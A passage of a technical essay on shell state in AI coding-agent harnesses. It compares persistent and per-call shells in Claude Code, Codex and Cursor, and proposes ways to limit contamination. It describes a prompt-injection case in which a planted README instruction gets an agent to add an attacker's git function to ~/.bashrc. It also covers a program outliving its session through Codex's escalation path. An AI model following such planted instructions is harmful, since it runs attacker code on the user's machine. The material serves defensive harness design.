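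The model also rereads earlier commands, because the harness sends the conversation again with each request. If the agent runs one command per response and then writes a final answer, the model reads the first prefix forty more times, the second one thirty-nine more times, and so on. For *n* commands and a prefix of *p* tokens, the total is

*p* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

or about 22,000 tokens here, compared with about 1,100 in a persistent shell. This overstates the difference in price, because providers usually charge less for text the model has recently processed. It is also small next to the rest of the conversation. If each command and its output otherwise take up 500 tokens, the prefixes make the conversation only about 5% longer.

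The agent can shorten the prefix to 18 characters by saving the three steps in a file and writing `. /work/env.sh && pytest`. But then the command no longer shows which database it uses, and any edit to the file changes every later command. If the harness accepts a working directory as a parameter, the agent can also leave out the `cd`.

A user can avoid much of the repetition by preparing the environment before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* tells users to activate the virtual environment, start any background services and export variables before launching Codex, so that it doesn't use tokens working out what to activate. This puts the set-up into *s*₀. It doesn't help when the agent creates an environment during the task, or when different commands need different databases.

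Repeated set-up can also be slow. Activating a Python environment takes a fraction of a second, but a project set-up script that takes two seconds adds 80 seconds over forty runs.

Losing an interactive program can cost more than any of this. Suppose a refund program takes 30 seconds to reach the line that calculates the wrong amount. The agent wants to ask the debugger five questions there, and each question depends on the previous answer. In a persistent terminal it starts the program once and waits 30 seconds. With per-call shells it has to start the program again for every question, with a command such as this:

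```
printf 'b 42\nc\np total\nq\n' | python -m pdb refund.py
```

The text before the pipe makes Python's debugger stop at line 42, print `total` and quit. Five runs take 150 seconds. If the program records a refund before reaching that line, the five runs also record five refunds instead of one.

The table compares these drawbacks. The last column describes a harness like Codex's, which starts every command in a new process but can keep that process running. Its entries apply only if the agent doesn't use this ability to keep a shell open.

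| | Persistent terminal | New shell for each command | New shells, but programs can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up text for 40 commands | 109 characters | 4,360 characters | 4,360 characters |
| Two-second set-up script | 2 seconds | 80 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Five debugger questions | 30 seconds | 150 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Database transaction across several calls | Possible | Not possible | Possible |
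| State of a command without a prefix | Whatever earlier commands left | The initial state | The initial state |
| Effect of a stray `exit` | The session and its state are gone | Only that command ends | Only that command ends |
| Sign that a command has finished | A sentinel, a prompt or a pause in the output | The process exits | The process exits |

For ordinary building and testing, starting a new shell each time is worth the small amount of extra text, because each command then shows its own directory and variables. Debuggers, database clients and servers are the strongest practical reason to keep a shell, but a harness can keep them running without also preserving the effects of every `cd` and `export`. A persistent shell is still better when set-up is slow and nobody can do it before the agent starts.

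### Scores and experiments

The mini-SWE-agent team supports its claim with results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub problems that an agent solves by changing a project's code. In 2025 the agent solved 65% of them, using Claude Sonnet 4 according to *mini-swe-agent*, a summary on the open-source project tracker sourcepulse. A Hacker News headline, *Mini-SWE-agent scores up to 74% on SWE-bench in 100 lines of Python*, gives a higher figure. Version 2.3.0 of mini-SWE-agent, from 2026, still runs every command independently.

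Wang and colleagues report 68.0% for OpenHands, also with Claude Sonnet 4. The gap of three percentage points is 15 of the 500 problems. Treating each result as an independent sample of 500 gives a standard error of about three points for the difference, so a gap this large could easily be chance. Even a larger gap would be weak evidence about shells, because the two agents also differ in tools and instructions.

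OpenAI stopped using this benchmark in February 2026 after an audit found faulty tests and evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training. The results still show that an agent could solve most of these problems without a persistent shell. But the typical problem requires a change to existing code, which the project's tests then check. An agent can do that without a debugger or a long database session, so the benchmark is a weak test of what an agent loses when each call starts a new shell.

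No published experiment seems to have compared persistent and per-call shells while keeping the model, instructions and other tools the same. The closest comparisons concern Python.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes an agent that tests hypotheses on a dataset. The agent's code produced 91 errors when its Python process kept variables between steps, and 1,213 when the process lost them after each step, mostly because the code used variables that no longer existed or defined the same measure in conflicting ways. Without the saved variables, each step also needed 3.9 times as much context, because the agent had to reload the data and explain its earlier calculations again.

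This is the best evidence for persistence, but it doesn't transfer directly to shells. A data analysis keeps large tables and long function definitions in memory, whereas a typical shell set-up fits on one line, which is why the estimate for the forty commands was about 5% rather than 290%. Counting errors also favors persistence, because the count includes missing variables, which stop the program, but usually misses old variables with the wrong value. In the pytest example, the persistent shell would have had no errors on call 30.

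*Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) also compares a Python interpreter that keeps variables with one that clears them, but the instructions change along with the interpreter. One group of agents is told that variables persist and that it should never re-paste code, while the other is told that it must redefine everything at each step. The paper therefore treats its comparison as one between two combinations of interpreter and instructions, not as a measure of persistence alone. Instructions would matter with shells too, because an agent that doesn't know its shell is new will leave out the prefix.

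*I-PTC* (2026), which proposes a persistent Python environment for agents, argues that hidden state is less of a problem for agents than for people. People who use notebooks, documents made of separate blocks of code, can run the blocks out of order or delete a block while its variables stay in memory. An agent's conversation records every block, result and error in order, so the model can work out the current state from it.

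The argument applies to a shell as long as the record is complete. The record becomes incomplete when the harness summarizes the conversation, another agent uses the same shell, or a sourced script sets variables that can't be guessed from its name. Even a complete record helps only if the model consults it. In the pytest example, the function definition could still have been in the conversation at call 30, but the agent would have had to connect it with a command it had written from habit.

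The system in *I-PTC* also keeps whatever a block changed before it failed, so the agent doesn't have to repeat finished work. Bash does the same, which can make a retry fail. If `cd build && make` fails because of a compiler error, the session stays in `build`. When the agent fixes the error and reruns the command, `cd` looks for a second `build` inside the first. The retry works in a per-call shell because each call starts in the original directory.

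### A terminal that persists only sometimes

In *Terminal Session Not Persistent in Virtual Environments*, an undated report on Cursor's forum, a user describes an agent that didn't always keep the same terminal. When the user asked it to activate a virtual environment and then install a package, `pip install` sometimes ran in the environment and sometimes in a new terminal. The user saw the same thing with Docker containers and with Vagrant, which manages virtual machines, and asked how to make the agent keep its terminal. The report doesn't identify the cause.

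The consequences depend on which environment the agent had entered. It might have activated `/work/.venv`, for example, or opened a shell inside a container to clear a cache.

| Next command | If the terminal is the same | If the terminal is new |
|---|---|---|
| `pip install requests` | Installs the package in `/work/.venv` | Installs it for another Python, or fails |
| `/work/.venv/bin/python -m pip install requests` | Installs the package in `/work/.venv` | Installs the package in `/work/.venv` |
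| `rm -r /data/cache` | Deletes the cache in the container | Deletes `/data/cache` on the user's own machine, if it exists |

If the shell always persists or always starts new, the agent can learn one rule. In a persistent shell, it runs the set-up once, and in a new shell, it writes the prefix every time. If the agent gets the rule wrong, the same error recurs every time, and the user can correct it by adding a line to the agent's instructions. An occasional failure is harder to correct, because a command that worked yesterday makes the set-up look right.

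The agent can't rely on a check made in an earlier call either. If it prints `VIRTUAL_ENV` and finds the environment active, the next call may still go to a different terminal. The check has to be part of the command that depends on it, or the agent has to write commands that work in both cases, such as the second one in the table. The agent then has all the disadvantages of per-call shells without their main benefit, because an old function, alias or option can still change what the command does whenever the terminal is the same.

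Harness developers can mix persistent and new shells by accident. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation advised developers to keep the bash session persistent, but a sample function just above that advice, meant for enforcing time limits, ran each command in a new process. If a developer used the persistent session for most commands and this function for slow ones, a `cd` in the session would not have changed the directory for the slow commands.

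Resuming an old conversation can have the same effect in a harness that is otherwise consistent. The OpenHands toolkit saves a conversation as a list of events. Loading that list later restores the messages, but doesn't by itself bring back a shell process that has ended. Unless the harness rebuilds the shell's state or tells the model that the shell is new, an agent that had activated an environment will see that in the messages and run its next command as if the environment were still active.

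## What still carries over when every command gets a new shell?

Claude Code, Codex and at least some versions of Cursor start a new shell process for each command, but each first loads some saved state, such as a working directory, the user's functions or a set of variables. An earlier command can therefore still affect a later one, depending on what the harness saves and when.

### Claude Code's change of design

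Claude Code began with a persistent shell. According to gerred's *BashTool*, Claude Code's tool description in April 2025 stated that all commands share one shell session, and that environment variables, virtual environments and the current directory persist. To limit prompt injection, the description also banned some commands, mostly browsers and download programs such as `curl`, but also `alias`. Banning `alias` removed one way to change what a command name runs, but an agent could still define a function or change `PATH`.

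One of gerred's sample commands shows how state could leak in that design:

```
export NODE_ENV=production && npm run build && node ./scripts/post-build.js
```

Many JavaScript tools read `NODE_ENV` to choose between development and production mode. If an agent sets it to `production` for a build in a shared session, the variable stays set afterward. If the agent then runs `npm install` in a fresh copy of the project, npm leaves out the development packages, which usually include the test runner, and `npm test` fails. In today's Claude Code, the variable disappears when the build command's process ends, so `npm install` installs everything.

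By October 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code stated that the Bash tool runs each command in a separate process. The switch to this design probably came between April and early July 2025, although no entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) from April to November 2025 announces it. The *Changelog* lists a fix for "PersistentShell" in version 0.2.32, dated 2 April 2025, but more than a dozen versions share that date and the fix may be older. An entry of 10 July 2025 reports that Claude Code moved its "shell snapshots" out of `/tmp`. A snapshot is a saved copy of shell state that a harness loads into new shells, so it would be of little use with a single shell that stays open.

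Anthropic still documents both designs. Its bash tool for developers, the one that comes with `BashSession`, keeps one bash process open for every command.

### What Claude Code carries over now

In Claude Code, the working directory can carry over. If Claude runs `cd` in the main conversation, later commands start in the new directory as long as it is inside the project or another directory the user has added. Otherwise, Claude Code goes back to the project directory and adds a notice to the result. For example, if the project is `/work/shop` and the user has added `/work/lib`, later commands start in `/work/lib` after `cd /work/lib`, but in `/work/shop` after `cd /tmp`.

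| Command in the main conversation | Starts in | Next command starts in | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cd /work/shop/billing` | `/work/shop` | `/work/shop/billing` | None |
| `cd /work/lib` | `/work/shop/billing` | `/work/lib` | None |
| `cd /tmp && ls` | `/work/lib` | `/work/shop` | The directory was reset |
| `cd billing && make`, if it reaches its time limit | `/work/shop` | `/work/shop` | The `cd` does not apply to later commands |

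In the third row, the agent loses its place in `/work/lib` after visiting `/tmp` once. The last row shows a different rule, for commands that reach their time limit. Claude Code normally moves such a command to the background instead of stopping it, and ignores any directory change inside it. The result returned to the model includes this information, unlike the timeout error in `BashSession`.

These rules would not have prevented the false report in the pytest example. The staging address and the `pytest` function would have disappeared, but the change of directory from `cd billing` would have carried over because `billing` is inside the project. Call 30 would have run only the 60 billing tests, which all pass, and missed the two failures. A user can prevent this with `CLAUDE_BASH_MAINTAIN_PROJECT_WORKING_DIR=1`, a setting from June 2025 that makes every command start in the project directory.

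In a subagent, a directory change never carries over to the next command. Running `cd build` and then `make` as separate commands can work in the main conversation but fail in a subagent, so the model has to follow a different rule in each.

Exported variables don't carry over in either case, but part of the user's setup does. At the start of a session, Claude Code sources `~/.zshrc`, `~/.bashrc` or `~/.profile`, depending on the user's shell. It captures the resulting aliases, functions and shell options and applies them to every command. If `~/.bashrc` contains `shopt -s dotglob`, an `rm -r *` from Claude would also delete `.git`, even as the first command of the session.

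On macOS and Linux, Claude Code replaces `find` and `grep` in Claude's shell with built-in versions of the search programs bfs and ugrep. Claude Code can also inherit functions from the environment it starts in. Anthropic (2026) changed the Bash tool on 30 October to clear any inherited alias or function called `which`, and to stop passing exported functions called `which` and `unsetenv` to commands. Before that, an inherited `which` function could have returned a false answer if an agent ran `which git` to check whether something had replaced `git`.

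### Variables the user adds on purpose

A user who needs the same variable in every command can define it in a shell script and set `CLAUDE_ENV_FILE` to the script's path before starting Claude Code. A SessionStart hook, a command that Claude Code runs when a session begins, can also supply the file's contents. Without this file, an agent that gets a new shell for each command would have to set the variable at the start of every one.

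As with any hidden prefix, a fault in the file affects every command. Until Anthropic fixed the bug in April 2026, the Bash tool produced no output if the file ended with a comment line. That would happen if Claude Code put the end of the file and the command on the same line, because bash would treat the command as part of the comment and not run it. The model would get no error message.

Cursor also has a sessionStart hook that can set environment variables for a session. In *Env exported in sessionStart hook does not persist across Cursor restarts*, a user reports losing these variables after closing Cursor and resuming the session. A resumed OpenHands conversation has the same problem.

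### Codex's snapshot

Codex used to start commands with `bash -lc`, which makes bash a login shell. A login shell reads the user's profile file but not `.bashrc`, so variables and aliases from `.bashrc` were missing. In September 2025, *feat: POSIX unification and snapshot sessions (#3179)* (jif-oai and Bolin, 2025) made Codex save the environment of an interactive shell to a file and source that file for every command.

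A later change, *feat: add sourcing of rc files to shell snapshot (#9150)*, makes the snapshot script run the user's startup file before saving the shell's functions and exported variables. Codex starts the snapshot when it creates a session, so it doesn't include variables the agent exports later. Since *core: reuse parent shell snapshot for thread-spawn subagents (#13052)*, subagents use their parent's snapshot instead of taking a new one.

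How much of the snapshot reaches a command depends on how Codex loads it. At first, the shell that sourced the file also ran the command. *Bootstrap shell commands via user shell snapshot (#10909)* changed the order of events, on 7 February 2026 according to *Agent IDE* (2026), a fork that preserves Codex's history:

1. Codex starts the user's own shell, which sources the snapshot.
2. That shell uses `exec` to replace itself with the shell the command asked for.
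3. The second shell runs the command, even if the snapshot failed to load.

Exported variables survive an `exec`, but aliases and unexported functions don't. By bash's ordinary rules, then, Codex's version passes on mainly variables, including `PATH`, even though the file also contains functions. A function called `git` in `.bashrc` would affect Claude Code's commands but probably not Codex's, while a changed `PATH` in `.bashrc` would affect Codex's.

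OpenAI now says the feature is meant to improve speed. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135*, lists it as stable and on by default, and reports a saving of roughly 200 milliseconds per command, or eight seconds over forty commands. Users can turn it off with `codex features disable shell_snapshot`.

### A new process with the old state

Claude Code and Codex take their snapshots once per session. Cursor 1.6.27, from September 2025, also saved the shell's state after running a command. In *Terminal tool no longer inherits environment settings (venv, direnv)*, a user had the agent print its shell's full command line. The output shows a new zsh process that reads and evaluates a saved state, runs the agent's command with no input, calls a function named `dump_zsh_state`, and exits with the command's status.

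The listing doesn't show what Cursor does with the dump. If it loads the dump into the next shell, as the design suggests, a function defined in call 3 still exists in call 30. Such a harness gets the practical benefits of separate processes but almost no protection from state poisoning. Nothing in the wrapper separates one command's state from the next, although the user guessed that it improves security. Saving and reloading state can also cause new faults. A step like this may have produced the empty placeholder function called `cd` that broke valid commands in Cursor, by copying the placeholder without the file that holds its definition.

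State may also have passed from one product to another. In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit*, a user closed Cursor's command-line agent and about 15 seconds later started a different agent, OMP, in the same terminal and repository. About 35 minutes later, OMP cleaned up a temporary directory unsafely, and the whole repository was gone within seconds. The wrapper around later commands still contained `dump_zsh_state` and another name from Cursor. The user blames the cleanup on a bug in OMP and only suspects that Cursor's leftover state contributed, so the report is weak evidence about the cause of the deletion, but better evidence that closing an agent doesn't necessarily clear the terminal it ran in.

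### Shell memory and durable state

Starting a new shell removes only what the old shell process held in memory. This includes everything in the earlier table of shell state, from variables and functions to the file creation mask. State in files or other processes is durable, meaning it outlives the shell that created it.

The same setting can be stored in the shell or in a file. `export NODE_ENV=production` makes npm leave out development packages, but only until the shell ends. `npm config set omit=dev` has the same effect on `npm install`, but npm saves it in `~/.npmrc`. If an agent runs the `export` in one call and `npm install` in the next, each in a new shell, npm installs the development packages. If the agent runs the `config` command instead, npm leaves them out, and keeps doing so in every project and in the user's own terminal until someone runs `npm config delete omit`.

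Shell state can also have effects that outlast the shell. If the agent runs `export NODE_ENV=production && npm install` as a single call in a fresh project, npm skips the development dependencies, which usually include the test runner. The variable is gone by the next call, but the test runner is still not installed.

| Durable state | Example of a command that creates it | What a later command does in a new shell | What removes it |
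|---|---|---|---|
| Project file | `echo 'DATABASE_URL=postgres://staging/shop' >> .env` | A program that loads `.env` connects to staging | Editing the file |
| Startup file | Adding a function called `git` to `~/.bashrc` | `git` runs the function, if the harness loads the file | Editing the file, then starting a new session |
| Tool configuration | `git config --global core.hooksPath /tmp/hooks` | `git commit` runs programs from `/tmp/hooks` | `git config --global --unset core.hooksPath` |
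| Installed package | `pip install 'requests<2.30'` | Programs that use the same Python get the old version | Installing another version |
| Background process | `DATABASE_URL=postgres://staging/shop npm run dev &` | `curl localhost:3000` gets its data from staging | Stopping the process |

The harness's settings also persist. A variable in a Claude Code settings file applies every time `claude` runs, while one that the user sets in a terminal lasts only for that terminal session.

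Background processes are easy to overlook because they combine both kinds of state. The server in the last row received its own copy of `DATABASE_URL` when it started. The shell that started it has exited, and `echo $DATABASE_URL` in a new shell prints nothing, but the server still uses the staging database for every request. In Claude Code, a background command from the main conversation keeps running after Claude's final response. Unattended sessions stop such commands after 30 minutes by default, while local sessions have no time limit. A background command started by a foreground subagent stops when the subagent's run ends.

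Much of the state that persists is intentional. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex first runs a set-up phase, which can use the network to install a project's dependencies, and then an agent phase, which is offline by default. The installed packages have to persist for the agent phase to be of much use.

### What a new shell guarantees

Earlier, *s*₀ stood for the fixed state in which every per-call shell starts. In these products it isn't entirely fixed, because the harness assembles it for each call from what it has saved, *k*, and from files and other things outside the shell, *w*:

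*s*₀ = load(*k*, *w*)

Starting a new shell for every command prevents one command from directly changing the next command's shell memory. A command can still change that memory indirectly by changing *k* or a file that the harness or the new shell loads.

| Harness | What it saves for later shells | When it saves it | What an earlier command can pass on through shell memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Nothing | Never | Nothing |
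| Claude Code, main conversation | Directory; startup aliases, functions and options | The directory after each command, the rest at session start | The directory, within the permitted folders |
| Codex, without an open shell | Startup functions and variables | At session start | Nothing |
| Cursor 1.6.27, if it reloads its dumps | The dumped shell state | After each command | Whatever the dump includes |

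Files still carry over where the last column lists "nothing". Suppose a planted instruction in a README gets an agent in Claude Code to add a `git` function to `~/.bashrc`. For the rest of that session `git` works normally, because Claude Code read the file before the change. When the user starts a new session, Claude Code reads `~/.bashrc` again, captures the function and loads it into the new shell it starts for each command, so every `git push` runs the attacker's code. By then the conversation that contained the README may be closed, and nothing in the new one refers to it.

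The delay depends on when the harness reads the file. Cursor's command-line agent starts a non-interactive zsh for its commands. Cursor's reply in *Cursor-agent does not inherit from direnv* explains that this shell reads only `~/.zshenv`. Zsh reads that file each time it starts, so a function added there takes effect with the next command.

Anthropic's `BashSession`, which runs every command in one shell, would not pick up the function from `~/.bashrc` even after a restart, because a non-interactive bash doesn't normally read that file. The persistent shell is therefore the safer of the two against this attack.

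## How can a harness keep useful state and limit contamination?

State poisoning can occur whether a harness keeps one shell open or starts a new one for every command. A harness that keeps useful state therefore needs other measures to keep old state away from later commands, make it visible, or limit the damage it can do.

### Directory and variables as parameters

A harness can require the model to name the directory and variables that each command needs. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects coding agents to programs such as code editors, has a request of this kind called `terminal/create`. The editor starts the command in a new terminal, with the arguments, environment variables and working directory from the request. The directory must be an absolute path. A request for the online shop's full test suite would contain these fields:

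```
{
  "command": "pytest",
  "args": [],
  "cwd": "/work/shop",
  "env": [{"name": "DATABASE_URL", "value": "postgres://localhost/test"}]
}
```

The editor immediately returns a terminal ID, so the agent can leave a development server running, as it can in Codex, and can read the server's output later and stop it when the work is done.

Declared state also improves approvals. If a request includes a directory and a list of variables, an approval rule can check those as well as the command's text. A user could then always allow `pytest` with the local database but still have to approve each run against staging.

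The list of variables may be incomplete, because a new process normally also inherits the environment of the program that starts it. docs.rs' *codex-wrapper 0.4.0* documents a library for running Codex from other programs. Its `clear_env()` function removes all inherited variables except those the developer names. The developer then has to supply even basic variables such as `PATH` and `HOME`. The documentation warns that this is "not OS or same-user isolation", since Codex can still read any file its user can. A `.env` file can therefore still select the wrong database.

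Declaring state through parameters takes about as much text as adding a prefix to each command. It also depends on the harness applying the parameters, which Cursor's shell tool failed to do, according to several reports. If the harness applies them to a shell that is already running, old functions, traps and options remain.

### One session per task

A harness can keep a persistent shell but close it when the task ends. In the pytest example, the agent would have one session for the refund bug and another for the shipping costs. It could still type a short `pytest` while fixing the refund bug, and the function would disappear when that session closed.

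Resetting the shell between tasks doesn't help when an early step contaminates a later one in the same task. It also requires the harness to recognise where a task ends. A request to change shipping costs looks like a new task, but "now check the partial refunds too" needs the old state. The harness could ask the model whether to keep the session, but a model that has forgotten about an earlier shell function has no reason to say no. A safer default is to start a new session for each user request and allow an explicit return to an old one, which shows that old state is in use.

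For subagents, the harness can open a session when the subagent starts and close it when the subagent reports back. It should choose the session names itself and reject unknown ones. Creating missing sessions on demand, as Cloudflare's system does, hides mistakes. In the Agent Client Protocol, a terminal's ID becomes invalid once the agent releases the terminal, so a late request gets an error instead of a different shell.

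### Restarting at set points

If a session has to last longer than one task, for example because set-up is slow, the harness can restart the shell at chosen points, such as when one agent hands over to another or before a command that deploys a program or deletes data. In the Kubernetes example, a restart after subagent A finished would have removed `KUBECONFIG` before agent B deleted anything.

After each restart, the harness has to run the set-up again. It should use a short list of commands that somebody has checked, not the session's command history, because replaying the history would recreate the fault. With a two-second set-up script, four starts over forty commands take 8 seconds, compared with 80 for a new shell for every command. The harness must also tell the model that the shell is new.

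Restarting the shell after a fixed number of calls is less useful because the agent can recreate the same state. In the pytest example, the harness could restart the shell after every tenth call. After the restart at call 20, the agent would still be working on the refund bug, so it would again enter `billing`, export the staging address and define the function. Call 30 would then run the same 12 tests as before.

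Restarting the shell before each consequential command targets the risk more directly, but the harness must be able to recognise those commands. A list could include `git push` and `kubectl delete`, but few developers would think to add `pytest`, even though the team may use its result to decide whether to release the code.

The way the harness ends the old shell also affects whether cleanup code runs. If it sends the command `exit`, bash can run an `EXIT` trap, which might delete temporary files as intended or delete the wrong directory. The `restart` method in Anthropic's sample code instead uses a signal that bash can't catch, so no trap runs and temporary files may remain on disk.

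### Why cleaning is weaker than replacing

An agent can try to clean its shell instead of restarting it. For the pytest example, this would work:

```
unset -f pytest
unset DATABASE_URL
cd /work/shop
```

To clean an existing shell, the agent has to know what to remove, but the functions that most need removing are the ones it has forgotten. A new shell starts without those functions, so the agent doesn't need to remember them.

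Cleaning also depends on the state it is meant to remove, because bash has to look up `unset` like any other command. Suppose an earlier script ran this:

```
unset() { :; }
```

If a script defines a function called `unset` that contains only a colon, a builtin that does nothing, then `unset -f pytest` prints nothing, returns zero and leaves the `pytest` function in place. Debian's *BASH-BUILTINS(7)* documents two ways around this: `builtin unset`, which calls the builtin directly, and `command unset`, which skips functions. But a script can also define functions called `builtin` and `command`.

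POSIX mode prevents functions from overriding some builtins. GNU's *4.4 Special Builtins* lists the builtins that bash finds before functions in this mode, including `set`, `exec`, `unset` and `trap`. A reply on the mailing list for bash bugs, archived by GNU (2023), confirms that this holds even if the function existed before POSIX mode was turned on. The usual command for turning it on, `set -o posix`, could itself run a function called `set`. The assignment `POSIXLY_CORRECT=1` has the same effect without looking up a command.

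Cleaning the shell in POSIX mode can still fail. POSIX mode turns on alias expansion, so an alias for `unset` that had no effect in a pipe-fed shell now takes effect, though writing `\unset` avoids it. An earlier `readonly POSIXLY_CORRECT` stops the harness from setting that variable to turn the mode on. A `DEBUG` trap with the `extdebug` option can also make bash skip any cleaning command the trap recognises. A harness would have to anticipate all of these from inside a shell that somebody else has already changed.

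Readonly variables and functions can't be cleaned, since even `declare +r` doesn't remove the readonly attribute, according to Debian. If a script sets `DATABASE_URL` to the staging address, exports it and makes it readonly, the agent can run pytest without it using `env -u DATABASE_URL pytest`, but the variable stays in the shell until the shell ends.

Replacing the shell from within is only slightly better. `exec -c bash` starts a new bash with an empty environment but in the same process, so the new shell keeps the old working directory, file creation mask, resource limits and open files. The harness should instead end the old process and start a new one from the harness's own environment. Cleaning is enough for a known accident, such as a forgotten variable. If nobody knows what changed, or a planted instruction may have caused the change, the harness should replace the shell.

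### Recording what changed

Bash can list nearly all of its own state, and it prints most of these lists in a form that it can read back.

| Kind of state | Command that lists it |
|---|---|
| Variables and their attributes | `declare -p` |
| Functions | `declare -f` |
| Aliases | `alias -p` |
| Traps | `trap -p` |
| Options of `set` | `set +o` |
| Options of `shopt` | `shopt -p` |
| Remembered program locations | `hash -l` |
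| Builtins that are switched off | `enable -n` |
| File creation mask | `umask -p` |
| Resource limits | `ulimit -Sa` and `ulimit -Ha` |
| Working directory | `pwd -P` |

GNU's *4.3.1 The Set Builtin* also describes `set` without arguments, which prints variables and functions together. The output omits attributes, so it doesn't show which variables are exported.

To see what a call did, the harness saves a listing before the call and another after it, then compares them:

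```
{ declare -p; declare -f; alias -p; trap -p; set +o; shopt -p; } > /tmp/state.1
```

The braces group the commands without starting a subshell. The harness should use a new file name each time, because `>` fails on an existing file if an earlier command ran `set -C`. It also has to ignore variables that bash updates by itself, such as `SECONDS`, which counts the seconds since the shell started. After calls 1 to 3 of the pytest example, the comparison would come down to this:

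```
- declare -x PWD="/work/shop"
+ declare -x PWD="/work/shop/billing"
+ declare -x DATABASE_URL="postgres://staging/shop"
+ pytest () { command pytest -q tests/quick "$@"; }
```

The comparison would be the same if a sourced script had made these changes. To find where a function came from, the harness can also turn on `extdebug` and run `declare -F pytest`, which prints the file and line number of the definition. Since `extdebug` also changes how traps work, the harness should turn it on in a subshell, as in `(shopt -s extdebug; declare -F pytest)`.

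Most changes are harmless, such as those from activating a Python environment, so warning about every change would soon produce too many warnings to be useful. A narrower rule is to warn when a function or alias has the same name as a program in `PATH`. This would flag `pytest`, but not the `deactivate` function that comes with a Python environment. However, it would miss the staging address, because no general rule can distinguish a wrong database from the right one.

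The shell itself produces these listings, so a function called `declare` can falsify them, just as a function called `unset` can prevent cleaning. The listings also contain the values of all variables, including passwords and access tokens. To keep these values out of its logs, a harness can compare the full listings in memory and log only the names of variables that changed.

Anthropic's sample audit log records each command and the first 200 characters of its output, but not the shell's state. Anthropic advises developers to add details that link each entry to a request, such as the user and the tool call ID, but doesn't mention shell state. A developer who wants to log it has to extend the function that writes the entries. Appending the state to the command's output wouldn't be enough, because the log would cut the output off after 200 characters.

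### Reading state from outside the shell

On Linux, a harness can check part of a shell's state without running a command in it, by reading the files the operating system provides for each process under `/proc`. For a shell with process ID 4312, `/proc/4312/cwd` is a link to its current directory. Other entries show its open files, resource limits, file creation mask and ignored signals. A shell function can't falsify this information, because it comes from the operating system.

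The variables are harder to get. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), `/proc/4312/environ` contains the environment that the program had when it started and doesn't reflect later changes. Jane Street's *inspecting the environment of a running process* demonstrates this with a small program that starts with only `FOO=bar` in its environment and adds other variables as it reads them from the keyboard. The file in `/proc` doesn't show the additions. For a persistent shell, it would therefore omit every variable that an agent has exported since the session began. A debugger can read the current values from the process's memory, but that is awkward to do after every call.

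The same limitation is useful for programs that the shell starts. When bash runs pytest, pytest receives the exported variables as they are at that moment, and its own `environ` file contains them. If the harness looked up the running test process during call 30, it would find the following:

| File for the pytest process | What it shows |
|---|---|
| `cwd` | `/work/shop/billing` |
| `environ` | `DATABASE_URL=postgres://staging/shop`, among other variables |
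| `cmdline` | The real command, ending in `pytest -q tests/quick` |

This reveals all three pieces of old state, including the effect of the function, although `/proc` can't show functions themselves. The harness has to read the files while the program is running, and many commands finish within milliseconds. To read another process's `environ` file, it also has to pass the permission check Linux uses for debuggers. Linux's audit system can instead record each program start with its arguments, but it needs administrator rights and produces a large log. Neither method records a builtin such as `cd`, which starts no program.

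### Telling the model

A record helps an investigator afterwards, but the information has to reach the model before its next command. The simplest way to do this is to return the current directory with every result. The experiment by Song and colleagues returned it only after a `cd`, and Claude Code returns it only after a reset.

A harness can go further and add a line about other state that commands have left behind:

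```
Directory: /work/shop/billing. Set by earlier commands: DATABASE_URL; function pytest
```

At roughly 20 tokens per result, this adds about 800 tokens over forty commands. It isn't lost when the harness summarizes older messages, because the next result repeats it. Like the log, it should contain variable names but not values, except for variables the developer has marked as safe to show. The directory must come from the shell itself, unlike the one in the misleading line in one of the Cursor reports.

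Before a command runs, the harness can also check what its first word refers to. In the pytest example, `type pytest` would have printed the function, and a person approving the command could have seen `tests/quick` in it. This check adds one lookup per command and does not cover variables.

The model may still ignore such a line, as it ignored `12 passed`, and is quite likely to after thirty results with nearly identical endings. Showing the full line only when something changes would make changes easier to notice, but an early warning could then be left out of a summary. A harness can avoid both problems by reporting changes as they happen and repeating the whole line at the start of each user request.

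### What a container protects

Running the whole session in a container or virtual machine, which Anthropic calls the real control, limits what a command can reach outside the shell but does not reset the shell's state. If an agent deletes the wrong directory in a container, the user's files are safe if the container has no access to them.

Results inside a container can still be wrong. If the pytest example ran in a container with access to staging, call 30 would still show 12 passing tests, and the agent would make the same false claim. The container would not protect the staging data or the customers who receive the broken shipping code.

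Network limits could have changed the outcome by accident. If the harness had blocked staging after the refund work, the tests in call 30 would have failed to connect, and the agent would have traced the error to `DATABASE_URL`. But the agent needed staging to find the refund bug, so someone would have had to remove its access between the two tasks.

Replacing the whole container is more thorough than starting a new shell because it also removes state that would survive in the new shell, such as startup files, background processes and packages. It also removes unfinished work unless the agent has saved it in a repository or other storage outside the container. Starting a container usually takes longer than starting a shell, and reinstalling a project's dependencies can take minutes.

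### Ending processes and permissions with the session

Closing a session should also end whatever it started and withdraw whatever the user granted it. Ending the shell process doesn't guarantee either.

Anthropic's timeout routine kills the shell's process group, which normally includes the command that hung. But according to GNU, `set -m` turns on job control, which makes bash run all processes in a separate group. If an agent sources a script that leaves this option on, a later timeout kills the shell but not the hung program. That program keeps the output pipe open, so the sample code that reads the pipe never finishes, and the harness hangs too. Stopping a whole container avoids the problem because it ends every process inside, whatever its group.

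Permissions also complicate closing a session. Codex has an optional mode in which a modified zsh intercepts each program that a command tries to start. A separate part of Codex, the escalation server, can then start an approved program with more permissions than the shell has. In early March 2026, OpenAI prepared this mechanism for long-lived sessions. In *refactor*, the message accompanying change #13392, Bolin writes that closing a session must also stop any approval in progress and any approved program still running.

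An earlier draft didn't meet it. In the review of the change, which Bolin submitted under his GitHub name as bolinfest (2026), in *refactor*, his colleague jif-oai described how a program could outlive its session:

1. The agent opens a shell, and a command in it tries to start a program that needs more permissions.
2. Codex intercepts the attempt and gives it to a separate worker.
3. The user or a rule approves the program, and the worker starts it and waits for it to finish.
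4. The session closes. This stops the escalation server's main task but not the worker.

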